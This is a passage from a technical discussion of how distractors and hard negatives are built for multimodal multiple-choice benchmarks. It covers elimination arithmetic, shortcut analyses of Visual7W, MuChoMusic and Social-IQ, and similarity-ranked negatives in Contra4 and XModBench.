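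This is an easy test because scrambled questions are easier to spot than the subtle shortcuts in real benchmarks. The extra parts also didn't help the methods much in predicting which models would succeed on held-out questions, where ordinary item response theory did about as well.

The estimates also don't carry over well to people. Uebayashi and colleagues asked crowd workers to answer 200 questions from each benchmark with the image, the text or both, and measured how much having both helped. This benefit had a correlation with M3IRT's cross-modal difficulty of 0.35 on SEED-Bench, about 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. The comparison is weak for MMMU and MathVista, because the workers answered only 41% and 23% of the questions correctly even with both inputs. Still, a question that these 24 models can answer only by combining the image and the text may not require that of a person,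 or of a later model that knows more.

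## Why random distractors give the answer away

A model can often rule out random distractors using only one modality. If the options for "What vehicle is pictured?" are "a train", "a bus", "yesterday" and "two", it can discard the last two without the photograph, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. The model gains less when more of the distractors happen to fit the modality it can see.

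### The arithmetic of elimination

Take an item with N options, of which one is the target and N − 1 are distractors. The target always fits the visible modality, and each distractor fits it with probability p. The solver discards everything that doesn't fit and guesses among the rest, so if k distractors survive, it is right with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaged over all the values that k can take, its expected score is

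(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) / (Np)

To see why, suppose that the target, like each distractor, fits only with probability p. At least one of the N options then fits with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, in which case the solver picks one that fits. Because the options are interchangeable, the solver picks the target with probability (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/N. It can do so only when the target fits, which happens with probability p. In a real item the target always fits, so the chance of picking it is the first probability divided by the second, or (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/(Np).

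| Chance that a distractor fits (p) | Score with 4 options | Score with 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 13% |
| 1 | 25% | 10% |

Random distractors usually have a low p, because most answers in a large pool have nothing to do with a given question. Adding more of them is an inefficient fix. At p = 0.1, a builder would need about 40 options to bring the solver's accuracy down to 25%, and chance accuracy would be 2.5%.

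The formula assumes that the solver never misjudges whether an option fits. A weak model will make mistakes and score lower. The other assumptions mostly make the formula underestimate scores. It assumes that the solver has no reason to prefer one surviving option to another, whereas a real model has learned that bananas are usually yellow. It also assumes that the discarded options contain no clues about the target, and that p is the same for every distractor in every item. If half the items had p = 0 and the other half p = 1, the average score would be 62.5%, not the 47% that the formula gives for p = 0.5.

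A solver doesn't have to guess evenly among the options it can't rule out. Always taking the first one left works just as well if the builder has shuffled the options. The order of the options does affect real models' answers. When Song and colleagues put the options of video benchmarks in eight different orders, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer on 37% of the items in the median benchmark, but its accuracy varied by only about five points.

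### Elimination in a music benchmark

*MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024) is a convenient test of the formula because it controls which distractors fit the question. Each question about a music track has three kinds of wrong option. One answers the question but is wrong about the track, one is true of the track but doesn't answer the question, and one is neither true nor relevant. A solver that reads only the text should discard the two irrelevant options and guess between the other two, scoring 50%.

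In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave the questions to eleven text-only language models. Eight scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. For the question "Which instrument initiates the piece?", Llama 3.1 70B ruled out "Rueful tune" because it isn't an instrument. It then correctly chose the acoustic guitar over the synthesizer and the vocals, reasoning that folk, rock and pop songs often begin with one.

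The models probably got a little past 50% by using general knowledge of this kind and clues in the options they ruled out. One item asks for the genre of a track and offers "Acoustic folk", "Techno", "Indie Folk" and "Features acoustic guitars". The last option isn't a genre, so a model can rule it out, but it accurately describes the track, which makes techno unlikely. Llama 3.1 405B reasoned this way and correctly chose indie folk.

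Weck and colleagues also tested each kind of distractor separately, giving five audio models the correct answer and one wrong option at a time. The two irrelevant kinds were about equally easy to rule out, while the kind that addressed the question was consistently harder.

### Elimination when nothing is hidden

Weak distractors also raise the scores of models that have every input, because a vague idea of the answer is enough to pick it out. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, asked the 2024 model GPT-4o to classify 625 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time when the distractors were three random class names, 90.7% when they were three names that another classifier tended to confuse with the label, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 names.

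GPT-4o's 99.6% is less impressive than it looks. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel the 625 photographs, and for 88 of them the new labels did not include the original one. GPT-4o still disagreed with the original label on only two or three photographs, so it must have picked that label on nearly all of the 88. With random distractors, a model can pick the target even when the target is wrong, as long as the other options are more obviously wrong.

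There is similar evidence from video. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) found accuracy significantly above chance on six benchmarks without the video. They also had Gemini 3.6 Flash watch the videos and answer in its own words. On EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos, two AI judges accepted only 22.6% and 30.2% of these answers as mostly correct. When another model matched each answer to the closest option, 73.9% of the matches were correct, not far below the 80.6% that Gemini scored when it could see the options. Many of the answers the judges rejected were therefore still closer to the correct option than to any distractor. The judges may have been too strict, which would explain part of the gap. On Video-MME v2, a benchmark from 2026, only 49.3% of the matches were correct, against 68.2% when Gemini could see the options.

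### What the distractors in Visual7W gave away

The most complete experiment on distractors is still that of Chao and colleagues, who changed only the wrong options in existing datasets. Their main dataset was *Visual7W*, which has 139,868 questions about 47,300 photographs. People wrote three distractors for each question after seeing the question and the correct answer, but not the photograph.

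Chao and colleagues trained a separate copy of their small neural network for each combination of inputs. For comparison, crowd workers answered 1,000 of the questions, with three workers on each.

| Inputs | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | – |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 36.4% |
| Image, question and options | 65.7% | 88.4% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% |

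Adding the question raised the score of a network that already had the image by only 3.3 points. It raised people's scores by 13.1 points, but they too could answer three quarters of the items without it.

The elimination formula gives a rough estimate of how well the distractors fitted each modality. With four options, a score of 75.3% corresponds to a p of about 0.19, and 36.4% to about 0.68. For the crowd workers, the distractors behaved as if about two in three fitted the question but only one in five fitted the photograph, as one would expect from writers who saw the question but not the photograph.

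Given the question and options, the network beat people by almost 22 points. It is very unlikely to have understood the questions better than they did, so its scores need a different explanation. It already had most of this advantage when given only the options.

### The frequency rule

Chao and colleagues traced much of the option-only score to an imbalance: correct answers appeared too rarely as distractors. The training set has 69,817 questions but only 19,503 different correct answers, so each is correct about 3.6 times on average. Drawing the roughly 210,000 distractors evenly from those same answers would have made each one a distractor 10.7 times, but the actual average was 7.2.

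About a third of the distractors were therefore never the correct answer to any training question. A model can memorise the correct answers and reject any option that isn't among them.

To measure how far this goes, Chao and colleagues scored every option with a rule that uses nothing but counts:

estimated probability of being correct = T / (T + D/3)

T is how many times the phrase was the target in training, and D is how many times it was a distractor. Dividing D by three accounts for the three distractors per target, so a phrase that was a distractor three times for every time it was the target gets 0.5. A phrase that never appeared in training also gets 0.5. With the average counts, T = 3.6 and D = 7.2, the result is 3.6 / (3.6 + 2.4) = 0.6. A phrase that was only ever a distractor gets 0.

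Choosing the option with the highest value, regardless of whether it fit the question, gave 48.7% accuracy on the test questions, almost double chance and close to the trained network's 52.9%.

### Three principles and two procedures

From these results, Chao and colleagues derived three requirements for a set of distractors:

- **Question-only unresolvable:** the distractors are as plausible as the target to someone who reads only the question.
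- **Image-only unresolvable:** the distractors are as plausible as the target to someone who sees only the image. They appear in it, or they correctly answer some other question about it.
- **Neutrality:** each phrase is as likely to be a target as a distractor.

Neutrality is the easiest to achieve, because a dataset builder can take all the distractors from the correct answers to other questions. Both of Chao and colleagues' procedures do this.

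To find similar-question distractors, the procedure ranks the other questions in the dataset by their cosine similarity to the current one, keeps up to about 10,000, and collects their correct answers in that order. For "What vehicle is pictured?" this should produce buses, ferries and helicopters from other photographs. Same-image distractors are the correct answers to other questions about the same photograph, collected in random order. If the train is grey and was photographed in the daytime, these might be "grey" and "daytime".

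Both procedures then try to remove options that are also correct. They drop a candidate if it contains the target or the target contains it, as with "daytime" and "during the daytime". They also drop it if its Wu-Palmer score with the target is 0.9 or higher. This score measures how close two words are in WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings. The filter can miss synonyms. "Lady" and "woman" score only 0.632, lower than "cat" and "dog" at 0.857, so "lady" can appear as a wrong answer when "woman" is correct.

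### Closing one side opens the other

Chao and colleagues built a version of *Visual7W* with three same-image distractors per question, one with three similar-question distractors, and one with all six. They retrained the network on each version so that it could learn any patterns in the new distractors.

| Inputs | Original | Same-image | Similar-question | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | 27.0% | 34.1% | 17.7% |
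| Image and options | 62.4% | 27.3% | 55.0% | 23.6% |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 84.1% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| Image, question and options | 65.7% | 84.1% | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% |

Same-image distractors reduced the accuracy of a network without the question to 27.3%, barely above chance, as intended. But they also made the answer much easier to guess from the question. "Grey" and "daytime" are true of the photograph but make no sense as answers to "What vehicle is pictured?", so a network with only the question and options scored 84.1%. Adding the photograph did not improve that score. An auditor who withheld only the question would have concluded that this version was almost free of shortcuts, even though it didn't require the image.

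Similar-question distractors had the opposite weakness. They lowered the question-only score to 40.7%, but the network still scored 55.0% from the image alone, and adding the question raised this by only 2.6 points. Distractors therefore have to be hard to rule out from either modality alone, or the network can use the easier one as a shortcut.

With both kinds of distractors together, neither modality alone was enough. The network scored 52.0% with all inputs, 14.2 points more than with the better single modality. On the original distractors, that margin was 3.3 points. People still answered 84.1% correctly, down from 88.4%, so the drop in the network's score did not come mainly from questions that had become unanswerable. Chao and colleagues attribute the four-point fall in human accuracy to the increase from four options to seven. A few distractors that were actually correct may also have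 contributed.

Chao and colleagues also applied both procedures to Visual Genome, a much larger collection of questions about photographs, and trained the same network on the result. Without further training, this network scored 60.5% on *Visual7W* with the original distractors, 5.2 points below the network trained on *Visual7W* itself. With the six new distractors it scored 58.1%, 6.1 points above that network. The *Visual7W* network seems to have benefited a good deal from patterns in the original distractors, which only a network trained on *Visual7W* could have learned. The comparison is not quite clean, because the Visual Genome network was trained on more data and on distractors of the new kind.

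### Where the procedures don't work

Yes-or-no questions leave no room for hard distractors, because the only sensible wrong answer is the opposite one. A solver without the image can therefore always reach 50%, whatever other options are listed. In the validation set of *VQA*, 45,478 of the 121,512 questions have "yes" or "no" as the answer. With both kinds of distractor, adding the image to the question raised the network's accuracy from 54.4% to 63.7%, a gain of 9.3 points. After Chao and colleagues removed the yes-or-no questions and retrained the network, the gain was 15.5 points, from 38.2% to 53.7%.

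The same-image procedure also needs several questions about each photograph. For datasets without their own distractors, Chao and colleagues filled any gaps in the set of three with the ten most common correct answers. This probably explains an odd result on COCOQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions. With same-image distractors, a network that saw only the options scored 70.3%. If most of the distractors come from a list of ten phrases, a model only has to choose the option that is not on the list.

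### Random distractors as a control

The combined version of *Visual7W* has more options than the original, and more options make a test harder. To separate the effect of the number of distractors from the effect of their kind, Chao and colleagues compared three sets of ten options, each made up of the four original options and six added distractors. The first set added the six hard distractors. The other two added correct answers to other questions in the dataset, chosen at random. In one, every answer was equally likely to be chosen, however rare it was. In the other, an answer's chance of being chosen was proportional to how often it was correct.

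| Inputs | Original four options | Six uniform random added | Six frequency-weighted random added | Six hard added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | 39.6% | 11.6% | 15.6% |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 53.4% | 40.3% | 22.2% |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 52.3% | 50.3% | 31.9% |
| Image, question and options | 65.7% | 61.5% | 60.2% | 45.1% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

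With uniform random distractors, the option-only network's accuracy was almost four times chance. Most of the 19,503 different answers are rare, so a uniform draw produces mostly rare phrases, and a common phrase among the options is likely to be the correct answer. Weighting the draw by answer frequency removed this clue and lowered the network's accuracy to 11.6%, below its accuracy with the hard distractors.

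An auditor who ran only the option-only baseline would therefore have preferred the frequency-weighted set, but that set did little to block the shortcut through the question. Six extra random options lowered the question-only score by 7.9 points, from 58.2% to 50.3%, while six hard ones lowered it by 26.3. A random answer common enough to look like a target still usually answers a different question, so the network can rule it out. The image-only score fell further, to 40.3%, perhaps because common answers such as colours and small numbers are true of many photographs. Using both modalities raised the score above that of the better single modality by 8.1 points with uniform random distractors, 9.9 with weighted ones and 13.2 with hard ones.

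### What a half-and-half mix leaves over

Even an ideal mixture of the two hard kinds doesn't bring a single-modality solver down to chance. Consider the train again, with seven options:

- the target, "a train";
- three similar-question distractors, "a bus", "a ferry" and "a helicopter";
- three same-image distractors, "grey", "daytime" and "two people".

A random guess among the seven options is right 14.3% of the time. Someone who reads only the question can discard the three options that aren't vehicles and guess among the remaining four, with a 25% chance of being right. Someone who sees only the photograph can discard the bus, the ferry and the helicopter, which also leaves four options and a 25% chance. Only a solver with both can narrow the list to the train.

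With *a* similar-question and *b* same-image distractors, the question-only solver scores 1/(*a* + 1) and the image-only solver 1/(*b* + 1), while chance is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). For a fixed number of distractors, an uneven mix raises one solver's score and lowers the other's. With five similar-question distractors and one same-image distractor, the question-only solver scores 17% and the image-only solver 50%. Adding more distractors of both kinds lowers both scores, but they stay above chance. With ten of each kind, either solver scores 9.1% against a chance level of 4.8%. As the lists grow with equal numbers of each kind, the ratio of score to chance approaches two.

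The results on *Visual7W* follow this pattern. If a question-only solver can discard all the same-image distractors, adding them to the similar-question ones should not change its score, and the question-only network's score fell only from 40.7% to 37.8%. The image-only network's score likewise fell from 27.3% with same-image distractors to 23.6% with both kinds. The image-only score is close to the theoretical 25%, but the question-only score is well above it, probably because some of the similar-question distractors did not fit the question. An average of word vectors is a crude measure of what a question asks, and even among answers that fit, some are more likely than others. An auditor should compare a single-modality score on such a set with 25% as well as with 14.3%, since a score between the two may result from the design alone.

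### Why few distractors fit both modalities

The remaining advantage would disappear if every distractor fitted both the question and the image, but Chao and colleagues point out that such an option is usually the correct answer. For "What vehicle is pictured?", the only option that names a vehicle and appears in the photograph is "a train". They therefore use neutral distractors, some of which fit the question and others the image, and leave distractors that fit both to future work.

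The exceptions are questions about one part of a picture where another part supplies a plausible wrong answer. If a woman in a blue hat is wearing a red coat, "red" is a good distractor for "What colour is her hat?" because it is a colour that appears in the photograph but is the wrong answer. Questions about position, number and who did what also allow this kind of distractor, but questions about what is in the picture allow it only when there are two things of the same kind.

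The better a distractor fits both modalities, the greater the risk that it is also a correct answer. Later methods handle this risk differently. Some rank candidates by similarity across as many as four modalities, while Adversarial Matching, a method for questions about film scenes, weighs a distractor's relevance to the question against its similarity to the correct answer.

### Later replications

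The networks in this study date from 2017 and are far weaker than current models. They also score each option separately, so they cannot compare the options. A modern language model reads the whole list at once and could score higher than the 17.7% that such a network reached from the options alone. However, the arithmetic of elimination doesn't depend on the model, and later experiments on video and music have reproduced several of the main results.

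In *DeSIQ*, Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) found that Social-IQ, a set of questions about people's behaviour in videos, is an extreme case of a dataset without neutrality. Its distractors differ so much from its correct answers that T5-small, a small language model, scored 100% from the options alone. It still scored 100% on four-option items when Guo and colleagues replaced each correct answer with the correct answer to an unrelated question. The model had learned to recognise correct answers regardless of the question.

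Guo and colleagues repaired the dataset by using correct answers to other questions as distractors, taken either from other videos or from the same one. On the four-option version with same-video distractors, T5-small's score fell to 29.2% when it saw only the options. With the question and options it scored 62.5%, and adding the video lowered this to 56.6%. Same-image distractors had produced the same pattern in *Visual7W*, where the question alone was enough and the image added nothing. Guo and colleagues call the repaired dataset unbiased, but their results support this for the options and not for the question.

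Their experiments also show that testing with a weak model can fail to reveal a shortcut. T5-small scored only 24.2% on the same items, with the same information, when it encoded the question and the options separately. The shortcut appeared only when the model could process each option in relation to the question.

In music, Zang and colleagues rewrote the distractors in *MuChoMusic* to fit the question. One language model proposed candidates, and another, Qwen 2.5 7B, selected the most convincing ones without access to the audio. They then measured how much probability Qwen assigned to the wrong options. Uniform guessing among four options would give 0.75. The average rose from 0.427 with the original distractors to 0.861 with the new ones, so Qwen now tended to give a wrong option more probability than the correct one. All eleven text-only models fell to near chance, as did four audio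 models when the music was replaced with random noise. On the original version, noise had made little difference to most models. By the rule of two-sided hardness, a set like this also needs a test with the music and the options but no question, because distractors chosen to fit the text need not fit the recording.

It is harder to stop current models from answering from the text alone. *PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure for 250 questions about short piano passages. GPT 5.6 Terra wrote ten candidate distractors per question, Gemma 4 12B ranked them by how tempting they were without the music, and a person made the final choice. Without the music, models still scored between 41.2% and 63.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The elimination formula gives these two scores when each distractor fits the text with a probability of about 0.6 and 0.3, respectively.

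Bradshaw and colleagues suspect that the person who chose the final distractors may have reintroduced clues. Gemma scored 44.8% without the music on questions whose distractors it had itself ranked as tempting, which is consistent with that suspicion. Distractors written entirely by people have not been better at preventing shortcuts. *HumMusQA* (2026) is a music benchmark with human-written questions and options, and a text-only model answered roughly half of its high-difficulty questions correctly.

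## Ranking negatives by similarity across modalities

Similar-question distractors come from comparing texts. This doesn't work directly when the options are a photograph, a sound recording and a 3D scan, because there is no obvious way to measure how much a recording resembles a photograph. One solution is to compare their captions. *Contra4* (Panagopoulou, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used captions to choose hard negatives for a benchmark that mixes up to four modalities.

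### The Contra4 task

Each item has a question and two, three or four inputs, each from a different modality (image, audio, video or 3D). The model must pick the input that best fits the question. A typical question is "Which scene is more likely to involve louder noises?" One input might be a recording of a carpenter's workshop and the other a photograph of a bathroom. Chance accuracy is 50% with two inputs, 33% with three and 25% with four.

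Panagopoulou and colleagues had in mind systems that receive several streams of data and must find the relevant one. For example, a clinician might have an X-ray, a stethoscope recording and a video of a patient, and ask which shows respiratory distress.

Contra4's task grew out of DisCRn (2023), a benchmark by several of the same people that also asked a model to choose between inputs from different modalities. DisCRn showed at most two inputs at a time and paired them at random. Contra4 adds larger groups and a way to choose inputs that resemble each other.

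### From captions to a finished item

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect inputs that already have captions. Panagopoulou and colleagues took theirs from existing datasets of images, videos, sounds and 3D objects, so they did not have to write any.
2. Turn every caption into an embedding with a single sentence encoder. They used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, freely available model.
3. Choose one modality at random as the anchor, and take an instance of it.
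4. Rank the instances of the other modalities by the cosine similarity between their captions and the anchor's caption, and pick from the thirty most similar. For a control set, skip the ranking and pick at random.
5. Give the captions of the chosen inputs to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and have it write a question that requires a comparison and has only one correct answer. The same model then answers the question.

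After other language models checked the answers, this produced 174,000 training items. The authors reviewed all of the test set's items, about 2,300, by hand.

The similarities in this example are invented. The anchor is a recording with the caption "A dog barks while waves crash on the shore".

| Modality | Caption | Similarity to the anchor (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A dog runs along a beach | 0.74 |
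| Image | A surfer carries a board across the sand | 0.49 |
| Image | A white kitchen with a gas stove | 0.04 |
| Video | Children splash in the sea with a puppy | 0.66 |
| Video | A man throws a stick for a dog in a park | 0.58 |
| Video | A woman slices onions | 0.07 |
| 3D | A brown dog with its mouth open | 0.61 |
| 3D | A small wooden fishing boat | 0.37 |
| 3D | An office chair on wheels | 0.02 |

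With so few candidates, the shortlist for each modality can be the top two rather than the top thirty. Suppose the draw selects the dog on the beach, the man in the park and the fishing boat. The language model then has four captions about dogs or the sea, and might generate the question "Which scene is farthest from the sea?", to which the answer is the video of the park.

A random draw might instead group the recording with the kitchen, the onions and the office chair. The language model could then generate the question "Which scene takes place outdoors?", and the answer would be the recording.

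For *Visual7W*, Chao and colleagues started with a question and its target, then looked for distractors. Contra4 does the ranking first, before there is a question or a target, so the anchor can turn out to be either the target or a distractor. In the example with similar inputs, it is a distractor.

Panagopoulou and colleagues also discarded questions containing certain words. Some of these words, such as "audio", "video" and "heard", could indicate a modality. Others, such as "sentence" and "caption", concern a caption's wording instead of the scene. The list doesn't include "noise", and the question about louder noises is one of the examples they gave the language model. A model that can tell which input is the recording might choose it for such a question without using its content.

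### Why similar inputs should force a comparison

Panagopoulou and colleagues say they chose these negatives to make unimodal shortcuts less likely. The random version of the example allows such a shortcut, because a model can identify the scene as outdoors from the waves and dog in the recording, without using the other three files.

When a question asks which of two inputs has more of some quality, making the inputs similar makes it harder to answer from one input alone. Suppose each item asks which of two scenes is louder, and loudness is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A solver that receives only one scene should choose it whenever its loudness is above 0.5. If the other scene is random, a scene with a loudness of 0.9 will be the louder one 90% of the time, and a scene at 0.6 will be the louder one 60% of the time. Averaged over all loudness values, the solver is right 75% of the time.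 If the other scene is instead so similar that it is equally likely to be slightly louder or slightly quieter, the solver's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance.

Ranking negatives by similarity works only if the inputs are similar in the property the question asks about. A sentence encoder mostly measures whether two captions share a topic. It would probably give "A dog barks at a stranger" and "A dog sleeps on a rug" a fairly high similarity, but if the question is which scene is louder, anyone who hears the barking can guess the answer.

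Similar inputs make a comparison more likely to be necessary but don't guarantee it, because a solver can answer some questions by checking one input. In the example with similar inputs, the video shows a park with no water in sight, so a model given only the video has nearly enough information to identify the scene farthest from the sea. The instruction to write a question that requires a comparison is meant to prevent this, but the language model can sometimes fail to follow it and still write an item with a single correct answer.

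### Choosing the encoder

The encoder determines which inputs count as similar, and a poor choice can bias the benchmark against particular models. If a builder ranks candidates with the encoder of one of the systems under test, the negatives will be the ones that system is most likely to confuse with the target. This will lower its score more than the other systems' scores, even if it is no worse in general.

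To avoid this, Dutta and Kanungo (2026), in *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?*, chose negatives with all-mpnet-base-v2, a general text encoder unrelated to the four systems they compared. They tested text-to-image retrieval, with captions as the queries. They took 5,000 photographs from Flickr30k, which has five human-written captions per photograph, and used one caption for each. They encoded these captions and calculated the similarity of every pair. For each of 1,000 queries, the candidates were the correct photograph and the 24 others whose captions were closest to the query.

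Even with a separate encoder, selecting negatives by embedding similarity may favour embedding-based retrieval systems, as Dutta and Kanungo note.

MMVP (2024) is a benchmark built from pairs of photographs to which CLIP gives nearly identical embeddings, but which DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, places far apart. The high CLIP similarity suggests that a model built on CLIP will confuse the two photographs, and the low DINOv2 similarity suggests that there is a visible difference that a question can test. A single encoder can't provide both kinds of evidence, since very high similarity may also mean that two images are near-duplicates. Because the pairs are chosen to be hard for models that use CLIP as their image encoder, a model with a different encoder may score higher without being better at seeing in general.

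### Captions or the inputs themselves

Captions let researchers compare any modalities that people can describe in words. Panagopoulou and colleagues call text a universal connector between modalities, because with it they don't need a separate model to embed images, sounds, videos and 3D objects in one space.

Dutta and Kanungo used captions to rank images, even though an image encoder could have compared the images directly. They reason that because the query is a caption, the most confusing photographs should be the ones it nearly fits. They also argue that people naturally express how similar two images are in language.

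Both reasons hold only to the extent that similar captions indicate similar images. Two photographs with the caption "A man rides a bicycle" may look nothing alike, one taken at night in the rain and the other on a sunny racetrack. Ranking by caption could then select a hard negative that a model can easily rule out. It could also miss a useful one, because two photographs that are hard to tell apart may have captions that mention different details. Dutta and Kanungo acknowledge that candidates close together in caption space may not be close together for the model that has to distinguish them.

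Ranking across modalities is harder because captions of different modalities have different styles. Captions of sounds tend to list events, such as "A man speaks and a door slams", while captions of 3D models usually describe one object. A sentence encoder's embeddings will reflect some of that difference. If a builder pools all the candidates into one ranking, the modality whose captions read most like the anchor's could fill most of the top places. Ranking each modality separately, as in the invented example, prevents this.

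Google released Gemini Embedding 2, one of the systems Dutta and Kanungo tested, in March 2026. It places text, images, video, audio and documents in a single embedding space, so a benchmark builder could use such a model to rank recordings against photographs without captions. The resulting benchmark could not fairly test systems based on the same model, and 3D scans would still need captions or rendered images.

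### How far down the list to go

Negatives at the top of the ranking are the most likely to be hard, but also the most likely to actually be correct answers. Further down, negatives gradually become no better than random ones. Contra4 picks from the top thirty, so if each is equally likely to be picked, the average negative ranks about fifteenth. Dutta and Kanungo use all 24 nearest captions, so every query's negatives include its closest neighbour.

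How hard the negatives are depends on the size of the pool as well as the cut-off. The top thirty are the closest 0.6% of a pool of 5,000 captions, but the closest 0.03% of a pool of 100,000. A builder who uses the same cut-off for a small test pool and a large training pool should expect closer negatives, and more false negatives, in the training set. A similarity threshold would be more consistent between pools, but an unusual anchor may then have no candidates. Neither study reports how the scores change at other cut-offs.

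### Who is the anchor

Dutta and Kanungo always use the query caption, which belongs to the target, as the anchor. The negatives therefore cluster around the target, and a model may be able to find it by picking the option most like the others. Contra4 does its ranking before it sets the question, so the anchor isn't tied to the target. It also chooses the anchor modality at random, so the same modality isn't always at the centre of the group.

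In groups of three or four, however, the negatives resemble the anchor but not necessarily each other. Suppose two negatives each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the anchor, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If they lie on opposite sides of the anchor, the angle between them is about 74 degrees and their similarity is only 0.28. In the invented table, the man in the park and the fishing boat each share something with a dog barking by the sea, but almost nothing with each other.

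This matters if the target is one of the outer inputs. If the boat is the target, only the anchor is sure to be anything like a hard negative, and a model may be able to rule out the park as easily as a random scene. A builder could prevent this by choosing the inputs one at a time and requiring each new one to resemble all those already in the group, but that would leave fewer candidates, especially for groups of four.

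### What the Contra4 scores show

The *Contra4* leaderboard gives separate scores for random and similar negatives. CREMA, X-InstructBLIP and OneLLM are research models that accept all four modalities, although CREMA also needs a rendered image of each 3D object. The caption baseline replaces every input with a caption written by another model, and Llama 3.1 8B answers from the captions alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash could not process 3D inputs, so its scores exclude items that contain them.

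| Model | 2 inputs, random | 2 inputs, similar | 3 inputs, random | 3 inputs, similar | 4 inputs, random | 4 inputs, similar | All random | All similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA | 71% | 64% | 61% | 55% | 45% | 39% | 60% | 53% |
| OneLLM, fine-tuned | 60% | 60% | 43% | 36% | 58% | 43% | 54% | 47% |
| Caption baseline | 52% | 46% | 33% | 33% | 26% | 27% | 38% | 36% |
| OneLLM | 52% | 52% | 16% | 22% | 24% | 27% | 31% | 34% |
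| X-InstructBLIP | 47% | 48% | 30% | 27% | 13% | 22% | 31% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 21% | 10% | 14% | – | – | 23% | 20% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 25% | 25% | – | – |

CREMA did best, with 56% overall and 42% on items with four inputs. It was the only model clearly above chance without training on Contra4. Its score was six or seven points lower with similar negatives, for every group size. If the roughly 2,300 test items are split evenly between the two kinds of negatives, the overall drop of seven points is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be noise.

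The other untrained models did about equally well on random and similar negatives, or slightly better on similar ones. They scored close to chance or below it even with random negatives, so harder distractors couldn't change their scores much. Their results therefore don't show that the ranking made no difference.

Scores well below chance need another explanation, because guessing would score higher. Panagopoulou and colleagues report that Gemini often failed to recognise all of its inputs, described only the last one and ignored the question. This probably reflects a problem with how it received or handled the inputs more than an inability to understand them. On XModBench, another benchmark from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 61% on four-option questions about images, video, sounds and text, including some whose options were four images or four recordings.

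The caption baseline, a language model answering from automatically written captions, scored no better than chance on two or three inputs. This is also puzzling, because a language model wrote the questions from captions, so a language model with good captions should do well. The automatic captions may have left out the detail that decided the answer, or the baseline may often have given answers that the scoring did not recognise. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

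Training on Contra4 raised OneLLM's score from 32% to 50%, but the trained model did seven points worse on similar negatives than on random ones. The gap was zero with two inputs, seven points with three and fifteen with four. With random negatives, the trained model scored higher on four inputs (58%) than on three (43%), although a fourth input adds another wrong answer to choose from. Training had raised its score on these four-input items by 34 points and on two-input items by only eight, even though just 3,000 or so of the 174,000 training items had four inputs. This could be due to a small number of test items or to a pattern in the four-input items that OneLLM learned to exploit.

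These results are now mainly of historical interest. In November 2025, the leaderboard listed no other models, and it has no scores for models released in 2026.

### Harder distractors in XModBench

Stronger models show the effect of similar distractors more clearly. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents each of 10,220 four-option questions in six arrangements, for a total of 61,320. In each arrangement, one modality provides the context and another the options. For example, a model might be given a recording of a dog and choose among four photographs, or be given a photograph of the dog and choose among four recordings.

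For its recognition questions, XModBench has an ordinary version, with options from different domains, and a harder version, with all the options from a single domain, such as animal species or musical instruments. A model that can tell only that a recording contains an animal may get the ordinary question right but will have to guess on the harder one. The results for two Gemini models are as follows:

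| Context → options | Gemini 1.5 Pro, ordinary | Gemini 1.5 Pro, harder | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary | Gemini 2.5 Pro, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio → text | 80.9% | 36.4% | 81.1% | 71.4% |
| Text → audio | 80.3% | 45.9% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| Audio → image | 34.4% | 30.0% | 76.3% | 65.3% |
| Image → audio | 41.9% | 34.4% | 88.7% | 79.4% |
| Text → image | 98.8% | 95.9% | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Image → text | 95.1% | 94.6% | 98.4% | 97.5% |

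Both models score about 81% on the ordinary questions, so they seem equally good at matching sounds to text. On the harder questions, their scores differ by 35 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro had apparently learned to place sounds in broad categories, which was enough to eliminate distractors from other domains.

Gemini 1.5 Pro matched images to text correctly on about 95% of the harder questions. Each question has the same content in all six arrangements, so most of the harder questions must have a clear answer. The model's difficulty was therefore with the sounds, and not with harder distractors that were also correct.

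The table also shows that a distractor can be hard in one modality and easy in another. Restricting the options to one domain lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 44.5 points when it had to name a sound, but by only half a point when it had to name an image. An encoder may place the names of two animals equally close together whether the item uses their photographs or their calls, so ranking by captions in a benchmark like Contra4 can produce groups that are much harder to tell apart by ear than by eye. A builder can detect this imbalance only by testing each combination of modalities separately.

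For many other tasks, Wang and colleagues made distractors by changing one property of the target. To test whether a model can tell where objects are, they swapped the objects' positions. To test counting, they offered the same action repeated a different number of times. In transcription questions, the distractors differ from the target by only one or two words. An edited distractor is close to the target in everything except the property being tested, whereas a neighbour from a ranked list may differ in unintended ways. However, each task needs its own editing rule, and there is no obvious rule for changing a quality such as how peaceful a scene is.

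### Harder does not mean more modalities

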